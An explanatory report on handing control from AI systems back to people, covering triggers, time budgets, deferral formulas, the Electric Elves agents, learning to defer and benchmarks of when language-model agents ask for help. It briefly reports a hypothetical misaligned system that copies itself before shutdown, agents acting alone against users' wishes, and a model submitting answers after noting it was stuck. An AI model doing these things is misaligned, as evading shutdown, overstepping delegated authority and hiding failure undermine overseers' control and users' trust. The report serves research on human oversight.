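# Handing control from AI systems back to people: general procedures, models of the human, and testing

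## What a hand-off from AI to a person is, and where the question comes from

A hand-off is the transfer of control over an ongoing task from an AI system to a person or team, called the *receiver*. It is needed when the system reaches the limit of what it can handle or fails, or when somebody stops it partway through. The receiver has often been busy with something else.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the person behind the wheel reads. The lanes ahead narrow for roadworks that the system cannot manage, so the car alerts the person with a chime and a message to drive. Or suppose a software agent, an AI program that carries out long chains of actions on its own, is moving a company's servers to a new version of their database overnight. At three in the morning, with half of the servers moved, errors start to rise and the agent pages the engineer on call.

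Neither receiver has much *situation awareness*, the human-factors term for perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means for the task, and anticipating what comes next. The engineer will perceive the errors as soon as she opens her laptop. She will need longer to understand that the moved servers are writing records the others cannot read, and longer still to anticipate that the backlog will fill the disks before breakfast.

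Some of the drivers interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of semi-autonomous cars, describe the same gap. One imagined the car handing back control to an inattentive driver, who "could theoretically drive off a cliff". Another remembered the system switching off in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway. Other participants found hand-offs predictable, and interviews cannot show how common either experience is. But they do show how the gap arises. A driver who relies on the system has little reason to track the road, so control tends to come back when the driver's awareness is low.

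### From shutdown to hand-off

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argue that people want the shutdown of an AI system to pass control safely to humans or to other AI systems. The report examines twenty-nine directions for AI research and how each might help humanity to survive the technology, and Direction 9 concerns shutdown. A system could be said to have shut down once it is "no longer exerting control over the environment", but a car at speed or an aircraft in flight becomes extremely dangerous when its controller simply stops controlling it. A hand-off therefore generalises a shutdown, and switching a system off is the easy case in which nobody has to take over.

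They suggest that a safe shutdown might mean reaching "a state from which a human controller can proceed safely". Whether a state qualifies depends on the human, so a *recoverable state* is one from which the receiver can proceed safely given a realistic delay and level of skill. In the server example, cutting the agent's access at three in the morning causes no immediate accident, but it leaves the company running a mixture of software versions that nobody planned. An expert who was watching might sort this out in minutes, while the engineer who was asleep might need longer.

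Critch and Krueger compare the problem to the one a company faces when an employee with critical responsibilities suddenly falls ill or stops cooperating. Colleagues can take over only if the employee's instructions make sense to people with less context and perhaps less experience. The comparison leaves out speed, which Critch and Krueger raise separately by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned in 1960 that people and machines work on different time scales and "do not gear together without serious difficulties".

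Critch and Krueger wanted to reduce the risk that developers deploy an AI system without realising that nobody can stop its effects on the world, or that humanity cannot survive them. General hand-off methods would make it easier for people to regain control when a system malfunctions or behaves drastically. Critch and Krueger also thought that hand-off drills might give people paid work and mental exercise in an economy where machines do most of the work and thinking.

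The question comes from Direction 8, on models of human cognition, where Critch and Krueger imagine an AI system that plans to pass confusing situations to people. Those situations might be too complex for people to reason about, or particular human biases might cause people to misjudge them. The system's designers would therefore have to allow for how people think as well as know what they want. Critch and Krueger conclude that designers may need "better models of human cognition" to develop hand-off procedures that are "principled and generalizable" and that "scale" as AI systems grow more intelligent.

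Critch and Krueger give the example of a self-driving car, which must allow for human reaction time when it gives control to a driver. Reaction time counts as a *human model* if the term covers any explicit description of how a receiver will perceive, decide and act. But it is a single number, so the example is much more modest than their claim. A human model could also be a detailed simulation of a person, which they warn could be used to manipulate people as well. Their "may" leaves open how detailed a designer's model has to be. In 2020 they could cite studies of particular hand-offs, such as from cars to drivers, but little technical work on strategies that would work across different kinds of systems.

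### What a hand-off is not

In a human override, the person takes control on their own initiative. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a mathematical treatment of shared control, distinguishes an override, in which the human asserts authority without the machine's agreement, from a coordinated hand-off, in which both sides agree. For software agents, *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) further separates interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user starts working directly in the agent's environment or on steps of its workflow. Either way, somebody must decide whether the agent should abort, finish or undo an action already under way.

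A person who overrides the system has usually noticed something, and so starts with some awareness that someone receiving a hand-off may lack. But people can also override by accident. One driver in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* explained that the car needs a little pressure on the steering wheel to detect that someone is there, and that a driver who flinches and grabs the wheel has taken control. That driver then faces all the difficulties of a hand-off without warning.

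Approving single actions is a different arrangement. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) uses the common terms for a person's place in a decision loop. With a human *in* the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it, which suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. A human *on* the loop receives status updates and gives guidance while the system acts independently. A human *out of* the loop receives no updates and gives no guidance, except perhaps at the start. An approver keeps up with the task because the system waits for each approval. The reader in the car and the sleeping engineer are out of the loop, and a hand-off requires them to take control of the task.

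*Deferral* passes one decision to a person while the AI keeps the rest of the task. The server agent might ask whether it may delete an old backup, then keep moving servers while it waits for the answer. Critch and Krueger discuss this under "deference to humans", with the example of a doctor who must ask for a patient's consent even when she is confident that the patient will choose badly. The person answering has to understand only one question, whereas someone receiving a hand-off has to understand everything that is still running.

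The idea most easily confused with this kind of hand-off is delegation to AI, because a growing literature calls that "handoff" too. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft posted for comment on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and count on them not to. They hand off decisions when the AI decides on its own, or when a human nominally signs off but in practice does whatever the AI recommends. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use the word for AI companies gradually delegating their own research to AI agents, first the work itself, then its review, then the decisions about what to pursue and what to release. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly uses "defer" for people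 deferring to machines. The forum's word for the reverse of handoff is "handback", which *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* uses for AI systems giving decision-making back to humans.

Delegating work to AI moves control in the opposite direction from a hand-off, but it determines what a later hand-off will be like. Pistillo and colleagues collect figures that the AI company Anthropic has published about its internal agents. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. If people had to take back control of that work at short notice, they would know almost none of it first-hand.

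### The parts of a hand-off

Lawmakers have had to define who receives control in the case of motor vehicles. The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it. With some exceptions, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, so legal responsibility shifts along with control. The industry standard SAE J3016, as summarised in FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, requires a person who is qualified, able to operate the vehicle, and "receptive" to requests to intervene and to evident failures. Neither definition requires the person to know what is on the road, which demands much more than being receptive to an alarm.

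In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received one draft regulation on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless there are objections within six months. The motoring federation FIA responded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* by asking regulators to make the role of the "fallback user" clear and to harmonise it across their rules.

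Once there is a receiver, a hand-off has six parts, and they come in order.

A *trigger* is the condition or rule that starts a hand-off, such as roadworks beyond a self-driving car's limits or a server error rate above some threshold. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a paper on software agents that predict their own failures, argues that the system should start the hand-off itself rather than wait for a frustrated user to ask repeatedly for a human. On this view, a timely hand-off is a sign of a well-built system, and a high hand-off rate doesn't necessarily mean failure.

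*Notice* is the signal that tells the receiver about the hand-off. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls it a "transition demand". If a vehicle's authorisation rules require one, the minister must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge can perceive it. In doing so, the minister must have particular regard to people with disabilities.

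The *time budget* is the time the system gives the receiver before it stops controlling the task. In the Act this is the "transition period". It must be long enough for the person to prepare to take control and then to take it, and the vehicle must keep travelling safely and legally until the period ends. *Takeover time* is how long the receiver takes to make a first deliberate control action after the request. If the budget is shorter than this, the system stops controlling the task before the receiver has taken over.

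Hand-offs also differ in the *information passed*. Section 7 of the Act, which governs transition demands, contains no requirement about it. The principles in *Agentic Metacognition*, which draw on customer service, call for the receiver to get an easily readable summary of the history, the user's details and every action the AI has tried or taken, and for the user to learn the reason for the hand-off. Yet none of these principles sets a deadline or provides for a receiver who never answers. Each field has worked out the part of the problem that matters most to it, time for cars and context for software, but the overnight server agent needs both.

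*Acceptance* is the point at which the receiver has control and both sides can tell. When the driver flinched, the car registered an acceptance the driver didn't intend. The same error can happen if the engineer taps "acknowledge" on her phone and falls asleep again.

The last part is the *fallback*, which is what the system does if no one takes over. For example, the car might stop, or the agent might undo the change. Under the Act, the vehicle must give a further alert when the transition period ends and must deal safely with a person who has not responded. A *transfer-of-control strategy* is a planned sequence of steps that sets who gets control, for how long, and what happens if nobody answers. It can include several receivers: "Page the engineer, wait five minutes, page her deputy, and after ten more minutes undo the change."

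### Principled, generalisable, and able to scale

Critch and Krueger do not define the three demands in their sentence. The definitions below are an interpretation of their words, chosen so that a given procedure can pass or fail.

A procedure is *principled* if it follows from stated aims and assumptions. If a manufacturer gives drivers ten seconds to take over because an older model did, the number may work well, but nobody can say when it would stop working. The rule in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* starts from the expected future cost of leaving the machine in control and the expected cost of having the human in control. The machine keeps control while the human's advantage stays below a threshold, and the threshold falls as the operator's propensity to override rises. An alert operator therefore takes over earlier than a tired or trusting one.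 The rule could still be wrong, for instance if the model misjudges how tired the operator is, but it is principled because a critic can find the faulty assumption and work out what the rule becomes without it.

A procedure is *generalisable* if it works in settings it was not designed on. Critch and Krueger give the example of a method for passing control from a single car to a single driver, which may not work for an automated air traffic control system because several human controllers would receive control at once and have to coordinate with one another. Success on more stretches of motorway would be little evidence that the method generalises to such a setting. A more informative test would violate one of the designer's assumptions, such as that control passes to one person who is already in the driving seat.

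A procedure *scales* if it still works when the AI is more capable than the one it was built for. This differs from moving to a new setting, because the task, the building and the engineer can all stay the same while the agent is replaced. Critch and Krueger give the example of a "suspend activity and power down" routine that shuts down many simple systems but fails on a powerful misaligned one, which builds and starts copies of itself before it shuts down. A procedure can also fail with a fully cooperative system. If the new agent makes in a minute the changes that used to take an hour, a summary the engineer could once absorb in five minutes may now describe a system that is unfamiliar to her.

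## Deciding when to hand over

The simplest triggers start a hand-off when the AI system is uncertain, when a mistake would be serious, or when a person would probably decide better. Each is usually sensible but fails in cases that are easy to describe. Most research on when to hand over concerns deferral, in which a person answers a single question. Its results also apply to hand-offs, but a person taking over control will usually need more time.

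### Simple rules and the cases that break them

A rule that hands over whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed level ignores how much harm a mistake would do, and it works only if the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the server agent hands over whenever it is less than 90% sure of its next step. It has two identical servers left to move and no reason to prefer either, so it wakes the engineer over a choice that doesn't matter. An hour later it is 99% sure that an old backup is useless, and it deletes the only good copy of the data.

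A rule based on stakes would have protected the backup. Some commercial agents already have one. When the agent reaches a banking site or an email account, the user has to supervise it directly, which *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* calls "watch mode". Requiring this too often interrupts people's work, and a person in front of the screen may not be paying attention. The rule fails when there is no time to hand over. If a lorry jackknifes one second ahead of the self-driving car, the stakes are high, but a driver who is reading can do nothing useful in a second, so the car has to brake by itself.

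Comparing the person's likely decision with the system's own doesn't account for whether the person will answer. If an agent pages an engineer because she understands the database much better than it does, but her phone is on silent, the disks fill up while the agent waits. The comparison also averages over cases that look the same to whoever is choosing. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this limit for delegation to AI, where a person decides whether to let a machine act without knowing everything about the case. An agent that can see only "write errors" has the same problem, because the engineer may handle most write errors better than the agent would but handle this one worse.

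Designers can also base hand-offs on signs of failure. The prototype in *Agentic Metacognition* has a second, smaller agent that starts a hand-off when the first one repeats the same call (three times, for example), runs for unusually long, or meets a task that looks too complex. Such rules are easy to apply, but they can trigger unnecessary hand-offs, since a healthy agent may also retry a flaky connection three times. The prototype succeeded in 432 of 517 runs, compared with 388 of 512 without the monitor. It handed over only three times, and only one of those runs succeeded, so something else must explain nearly all of the improvement, and the results provide little evidence for or against hand-offs.

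DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, combine uncertainty and stakes in one formula. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right, *c_w* the cost of acting wrongly, and *c_ℓ* the smaller cost of a person's time. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *c_w* on average and asking costs *c_ℓ*, so the AI should ask whenever

*p* < 1 − *c_ℓ* / *c_w*.

If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the AI should act only when it is at least 75% sure. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%. This rule handles both the identical servers and the backup. But it assumes that the person is always right, always available and equally burdensome to ask every time, so it still fails in the case of the engineer whose phone is silent.

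### The Electric Elves

In 2000 the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California gave members of a research group personal software agents, each called Friday, as part of a system called the Electric Elves. Friday could reschedule meetings, order lunch, volunteer its user for research presentations and track the user's location. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what happened when Friday had to choose between acting and asking. The group learned how much it matters whether anyone answers when an agent asks.

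The hardest thing for Friday to judge was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user generally knew, while Friday had at best a location signal and a calendar. But constant questions would annoy the user, and other people might be left in the meeting room while Friday waited for an answer.

The first version learned its rules from examples. When a decision came up, Friday recorded a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard algorithm turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of questions that end in a choice. One tree picked the action, and the other whether to act or ask.

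Early tests were promising, but when the second tree's output was to ask the user, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply, which left colleagues waiting in meetings. The researchers therefore had Friday act on its own if the user had not replied within five minutes. Performance improved, and the group began to run the system around the clock.

Then one Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. The same Friday volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to choose. One Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

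The time limit was fundamentally flawed. Friday asked about a decision because its user was better placed to make it, and five minutes of silence did not improve Friday's own judgement. The repeated delays had a different cause. Friday correctly applied a learned rule each time, and one five-minute delay is a minor nuisance, but the rule did not account for earlier delays or the possibility of another.

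### Planning the whole sequence

Scerri and colleagues concluded that the agent should choose a whole transfer-of-control strategy in advance. They write each strategy as a string of letters, in which *H* gives the decision to the human, *A* gives it to the agent, and a number in brackets limits the wait. *H*(5)*A* means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone", which is the strategy that failed. A third letter, *D*, means changing the arrangements with everyone else to gain time, for example by moving a meeting back fifteen minutes. Under *HDHA*, the agent would ask, delay the meeting, ask again, and then decide alone.

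To compare strategies, the agent needs four quantities:

- **Decision quality**: how good a decision by each party is likely to be, allowing for the cost of mistakes.
- **Response probability**: how likely each party is to answer at each moment after the request.
- **Waiting cost**: the harm done by having no decision yet, which typically grows with time.
- **The cost of buying time**: what a *D* action costs, along with how much time pressure it removes.

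For a strategy that asks a person, waits until time *T* and then lets the AI decide, the expected utility is

EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q_H* − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q_A* − *W*(*T*)].

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, *W*(*t*) is the waiting cost so far, and *Q_H* and *Q_A* are the values of the human's and the AI's decisions. *S*(*T*) is the probability that no answer has come by time *T*. The integral adds up every moment at which the person might answer, each weighted by its probability. The last term covers the case where no answer comes by *T* and the AI decides, after the full waiting cost has built up. A strategy with more steps has more terms like these, and each *D* subtracts its own cost but reduces later waiting costs.

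Suppose the server agent must decide whether to undo the migration or continue. The engineer's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4, in whatever units the company uses. Waiting *t* minutes does 0.05*t*² of damage in the same units, because errors accumulate faster the longer the agent waits. The engineer's response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five minutes, so her chance of answering in the next minute is the same however long she has been silent.

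The best time limit comes from comparing one more moment of waiting with giving up. The engineer answers at a rate of one fifth per minute, and her answer is worth 6 more than the agent's, so waiting gains 6/5 = 1.2 per minute. The waiting cost rises at 0.1*t* per minute. The two are equal at 12 minutes, and after that waiting costs more than it gains. With these numbers the integral works out to

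EU(*T*) = 7.5 + e^(−*T*/5) × (0.5*T* − 3.5),

which is about 7.7 at 12 minutes. Waiting indefinitely is worth 7.5, and acting alone is worth 4. Most of the benefit comes from asking at all, since the engineer answers within 12 minutes about 91% of the time.

But suppose the designer measured those response times during the day, and the mean at night is 20 minutes. The engineer then answers within 12 minutes only 45% of the time, and the strategy is worth about 1.8, less than not asking. Waiting gains only 6/20 = 0.3 per minute, so the best time limit is 3 minutes, which is worth about 4.4.

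| Time limit | Value if the mean response is 5 minutes | Value if the mean response is 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 minutes | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 minutes | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| 12 minutes | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Wait indefinitely | 7.5 | −30 |

In the table, a short limit is the better choice when the designer doesn't know which mean is right. A five-minute limit gives up 0.6 if the engineer is quick and about 0.1 if she is slow, while a 12-minute limit gives up 2.6 if she is slow. The agent could also treat the lack of an answer as evidence that she is slow. If the two means seemed equally likely at the start, 12 minutes without an answer would raise the probability of the slower one to about 86%.

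Five minutes was also Friday's limit, and it worked badly because some of Friday's decisions were worth far less than 4. If the agent's guess were worth −40, because it might cancel something important, a five-minute limit would be worth about −9 even with the quick engineer. The best limit would then be 100 minutes, which in practice means waiting for her. How well a time limit works therefore depends on what the agent does when time runs out.

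Whether the agent should take a decision back also depends on how the cost of waiting grows over time. Scerri and colleagues prove that it should do so only if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference in decision quality. If waiting cost the company a steady 0.5 a minute, the agent should never take the decision back from the quick engineer, because each extra minute would still gain 1.2.

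### From the formula to a working system

Friday's situation kept changing while it waited, so the researchers built the four quantities into a *Markov decision process*, a standard model for planning under uncertainty. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward or penalty along the way. An algorithm then works out the best action for every state, taking into account what might follow.

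The state for each meeting included who had control, whether anyone had replied, the time, how often Friday had already moved the meeting, and where the user was. There were about 2,800 states per meeting. Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting, cancel it, or announce whether the user would attend. The rewards covered the value of the meeting with and without the user, the time colleagues spent waiting, and a penalty for interrupting the user, which was higher for a phone message than for a box on the screen. Each delay also carried a penalty, which was infinite for the fourth, so Friday could not repeat the 50 small postponements.

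By rough estimates, users replied in about five minutes at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device, and took about two days to decide whether to give a talk. With these figures, for a small meeting when the user was in the office, asking before acting was worth 41.9, acting alone 14.8, and waiting indefinitely −277. No single strategy did well in every situation. For the recurring choice of a presenter for the research meeting, conditions varied so little that three lines of code closed the bidding at nearly the same times as the full model.

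Users could also overrule the planner in advance. Some barred Friday from moving meetings into the lunch hour, and others required it to ask them in situations where they knew they would reply.

Ten people used the new system heavily between June and December 2000, and their Friday agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays without asking. None of the earlier serious mistakes recurred, and typical mistakes were now small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some users adapted by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

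This is good evidence that planning ahead prevents the particular errors that rigid rules had caused, but weaker evidence that the strategies were the best available. The researchers compared the system with its predecessor, they were among its users, and they acknowledge that subjective feedback made it hard to tell whether a choice was optimal. The model also handled one decision at a time, although a user who receives many questions at once is less likely to answer any of them quickly.

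No one took over a running task, either. Users answered questions about their own plans, which required no briefing, and the model did not allow for wrong answers. But an engineer who wakes up to a half-finished migration can answer promptly and be wrong.

### Learning when the person is right

A branch of machine learning called *learning to defer* replaces that assumption with data about the person's mistakes. The AI system has two parts: a classifier that gives an answer for each case, and a deferral rule that sends some cases to a person. For each past case *x*, the designer needs the correct answer *y* and the answer *m* that the person gave. Training then tries to minimise the average of

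[the AI keeps the case and its answer differs from *y*] + [the person gets the case and *m* differs from *y*],

where each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not. The second bracket is the human-accuracy term. If the system could minimise this perfectly, it would defer whenever the person is more likely than the classifier to be right about cases like *x*.

The two parts should be trained together, because the classifier that works best with a person may be less accurate alone. Suppose that half of a company's alarms concern disks and half concern the network. The engineer diagnoses 90% of disk alarms correctly and 60% of network alarms. A classifier that diagnoses 80% of each kind correctly is 80% accurate alone, and the pair is 85% accurate if the engineer handles the disk alarms. Another classifier, which is right on only 50% of disk alarms but 95% of network alarms, is 72.5%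 accurate alone, but the pair is 92.5% accurate with the same division of work.

The objective is hard to minimise directly because it counts whole errors, so it changes in jumps and gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. Researchers therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and try to prove that minimising it also minimises the original objective. Mozannar and Sontag gave the first surrogate with this guarantee for learning to defer in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their guarantee assumes that the system can choose from all possible functions, whereas a real model belongs to a limited family. The surrogate in *Who Should Predict?* (2023) has a different guarantee, that training will find a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors if the family contains such a pair. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent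 Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addresses whether one surrogate can have both properties, which earlier work had left open.

These results help only if the designer knows where people go wrong, and finding out requires human answers, which are expensive to collect. The method in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) asks a person about cases where candidate models of that person's errors disagree. Once it has learned where the person goes wrong, it trains the classifier and the deferral rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) handles several experts, who may be people or other models, with a separate cost for deferring to each. The server agent could then choose between the engineer on call, a database specialist and a more expensive AI model.

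Learning to defer usually models an expert as a fixed function of the case, so it assumes that an on-call engineer is as accurate at three in the morning, after six other pages, as she is at noon. Letting her accuracy drift or fall with fatigue would take a richer human model. A hand-off procedure needs to estimate both how good the person's answer will be and when it will arrive. Basic learning to defer estimates only the first, and the Electric Elves estimated only the second.

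### Whether language-model agents know when to ask

In software agents built on language models, the model that does the work often also decides when to stop and ask a person, without a separate deferral rule. In 2026, several groups tested how well models make this decision.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models from four families decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether readers would consider a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. In most conditions the prompt indicated how accurate a prediction would be in that kind of case, so the researchers could find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

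These thresholds varied widely, and neither a model's size nor its family predicted them. GPT-5-mini switched from escalating to acting at about 53% accuracy, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family, switched at about 91%. Llama 3.3 70B escalated more than half of the time whatever the accuracy. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore unintentionally change how often its engineers are woken.

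The researchers then removed the accuracy signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide large errors in either direction. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

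Teaching a model the cost formula is easier than getting it to estimate its own accuracy, *p*. Training on worked examples of the formula brought one small model to almost perfect escalation, even on a type of decision it had not trained on, but the prompt still supplied *p*. Without that figure, its score fell to about 84% because it made up accuracy estimates.

Real tasks are also difficult because the agent must first notice that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators removed three to five pieces of information from each task or made them unclear. In one database task, the agent must find "quick pit stops" but isn't told how many seconds count as quick. Agents could ask questions of a simulated human, which was a language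 model. It gave the missing fact if the question targeted a real gap and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

Most of the gaps become apparent only after work has started. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database task but not explore the database, it asked questions about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. A check at the start of a job would therefore miss most of the reasons to ask.

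Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions by *recall*, the share of gaps it asks about, and *precision*, the share of its questions that target a gap. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%. The table also gives the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

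| Model | Queries: given all information | Queries: must ask | Queries: Ask-F1 | Software: given all information | Software: must ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

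All four models could complete most of the tasks when they had the facts, but they did far worse when they had to ask for them. The OpenAI models usually didn't notice that information was missing and worked from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked broad questions about the databases, many of which didn't get the missing information. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, so a handover trigger can fail even after the system has detected the problem.

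The size of the drop is partly due to the test's design. A model has to resolve every gap to pass, and the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking. Ask-F1 also weights precision and recall equally, whereas under the cost formula an agent could ask many more questions when mistakes are serious. In the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 but the highest completion rate. The simulated human answers at once and is never wrong. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

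Models do seem to be able to learn when and what to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters by rewarding questions about missing information and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. The test sets had only 30 tasks in each field, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

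*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats the decision to hand a task to a stronger AI model as an *optimal stopping* problem, in which an agent must choose when to stop gathering evidence and act on it. As a junior model works, it uses signs of uncertainty in its own output to update the probability that it will eventually succeed, and it defers when that has the higher expected value. A short-sighted version compares only asking now with never asking. The optimal version also considers that one more step might make the choice clear, so its threshold is different. In the proofs and simulations, the method's success depends on calibration, meaning that the agent's probabilities match how often it succeeds. It is not yet known whether the signals from current language models are calibrated enough. Because the receiver is another AI model, the method does not have to predict when a person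 will be ready to take over.

### Who interrupts whom in practice

Benchmarks show whether an agent asks when it should, but not how often agents and people stop the work in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures this in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked questions and people interrupted it more often as tasks became more complex, and Claude's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

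Claude most often stopped work to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), or to clarify a vague request (13%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Those corrections suggest that Claude also sometimes failed to ask when it should have, the failure that Trinh and colleagues measured.

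New users interrupted about 5% of Claude's turns (a turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users were also about twice as likely to let Claude run without approving each action. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong, although approving everything in advance can also be a sign of fatigue.

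Anthropic points out that none of this shows that Claude stops at the right moments. Claude may ask unnecessary questions, and product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it asks. Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping into categories, and nobody could check the conversations by hand for privacy reasons.

Almost all of the stops that Claude started were deferrals, in which the person answered a question or granted access and Claude carried on. The stops closest to a transfer of control were started by people. About 7% of interruptions happened because people wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, and another 7% because they had enough help to continue alone. These people were using Claude interactively and chose when to take over, which the engineer asleep at three in the morning cannot do.

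## From what state, and with how much notice, to hand over

A sleeping engineer needs time to wake up, and the servers must still be in a recoverable state when she does, meaning one from which she can proceed safely. Critch and Krueger, who proposed this aim for a safe shutdown, do not say how likely it must be that she can. Nobody responds promptly and correctly every time, so no state would qualify if the definition required certainty. A usable definition has to specify how probable a safe recovery must be.

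### What makes a state recoverable

Call a state recoverable at the 99.9% level if the task stays safe at least 99.9% of the time when the receiver takes over after a random delay and then acts with realistic skill. The probability of staying safe is

*R* = ∫₀ᴮ *P*(*t*) *K*(*t*) d*t* + *S*(*B*) *F*.

*B* is the time budget. *P*(*t*) is the probability density of the receiver taking over at time *t* after the request, and *K*(*t*) is the probability that a receiver who takes over at time *t* keeps the task safe. *S*(*B*) is the probability that nobody has taken over when the budget runs out, and *F* is the probability that the fallback then works. The formula resembles the one for choosing how long to wait for an answer, except that the task keeps changing during the wait, so the person's chance of success depends on when they take over.

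*P* and *S* describe how quickly people respond. *K* depends partly on the road or the servers, because an obstacle gets closer while the driver looks up. It also depends on how well people steer, or diagnose a database, just after an interruption. Both the delay and the skill therefore come from a human model, so a state that one receiver can recover from may not be recoverable for another.

Critch and Krueger suggest that early prototypes could use another AI system, or several different ones, in place of the human controller, which would be much cheaper than recruiting people. But an AI stand-in may take over at once and read every line of the logs, so a designer who didn't slow it down would label far too many states as recoverable.

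### Calling a person several steps before failure

A designer can try to build a controller that always asks the driver to take over early enough, instead of one that waits for danger and then checks whether the driver has time. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) does this with *synthesis*, which means generating a controller automatically from a precise statement of what it must do.

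The designer writes the rules in a logic that can express "always", "next" and "eventually", along with what the controller may assume about its surroundings. A program then treats driving as a game. The surroundings make a move, the controller replies, and the surroundings win if they can force the controller to break a rule. If the controller can always win, the program produces a fully automatic controller and no person is necessary. Otherwise it goes through five steps:

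1. It works out a *counterstrategy*, a way for the surroundings to force a failure, and draws it as a graph. Each node is a situation and each arrow is a possible next move.
2. It marks the failure-prone nodes. At some of these, every reply breaks a rule immediately. At others, the surroundings can trap the controller in a loop where something that must eventually happen never does.
3. It removes every node fewer than *T* steps from a failure-prone one, where *T* is the person's response time.
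4. It gives each remaining arrow a cost, which is the chance of that move multiplied by the distance to failure and by a penalty that the designer chooses. Distance counts because a person who takes over earlier has to stay in control for longer.
5. It finds the cheapest set of arrows that cuts every route from the start to a failure. These arrows become the triggers.

A monitor then watches for those moves and calls the person when one occurs. The automatic controller is certain to follow the rules until the call and for the *T* − 1 steps after it.

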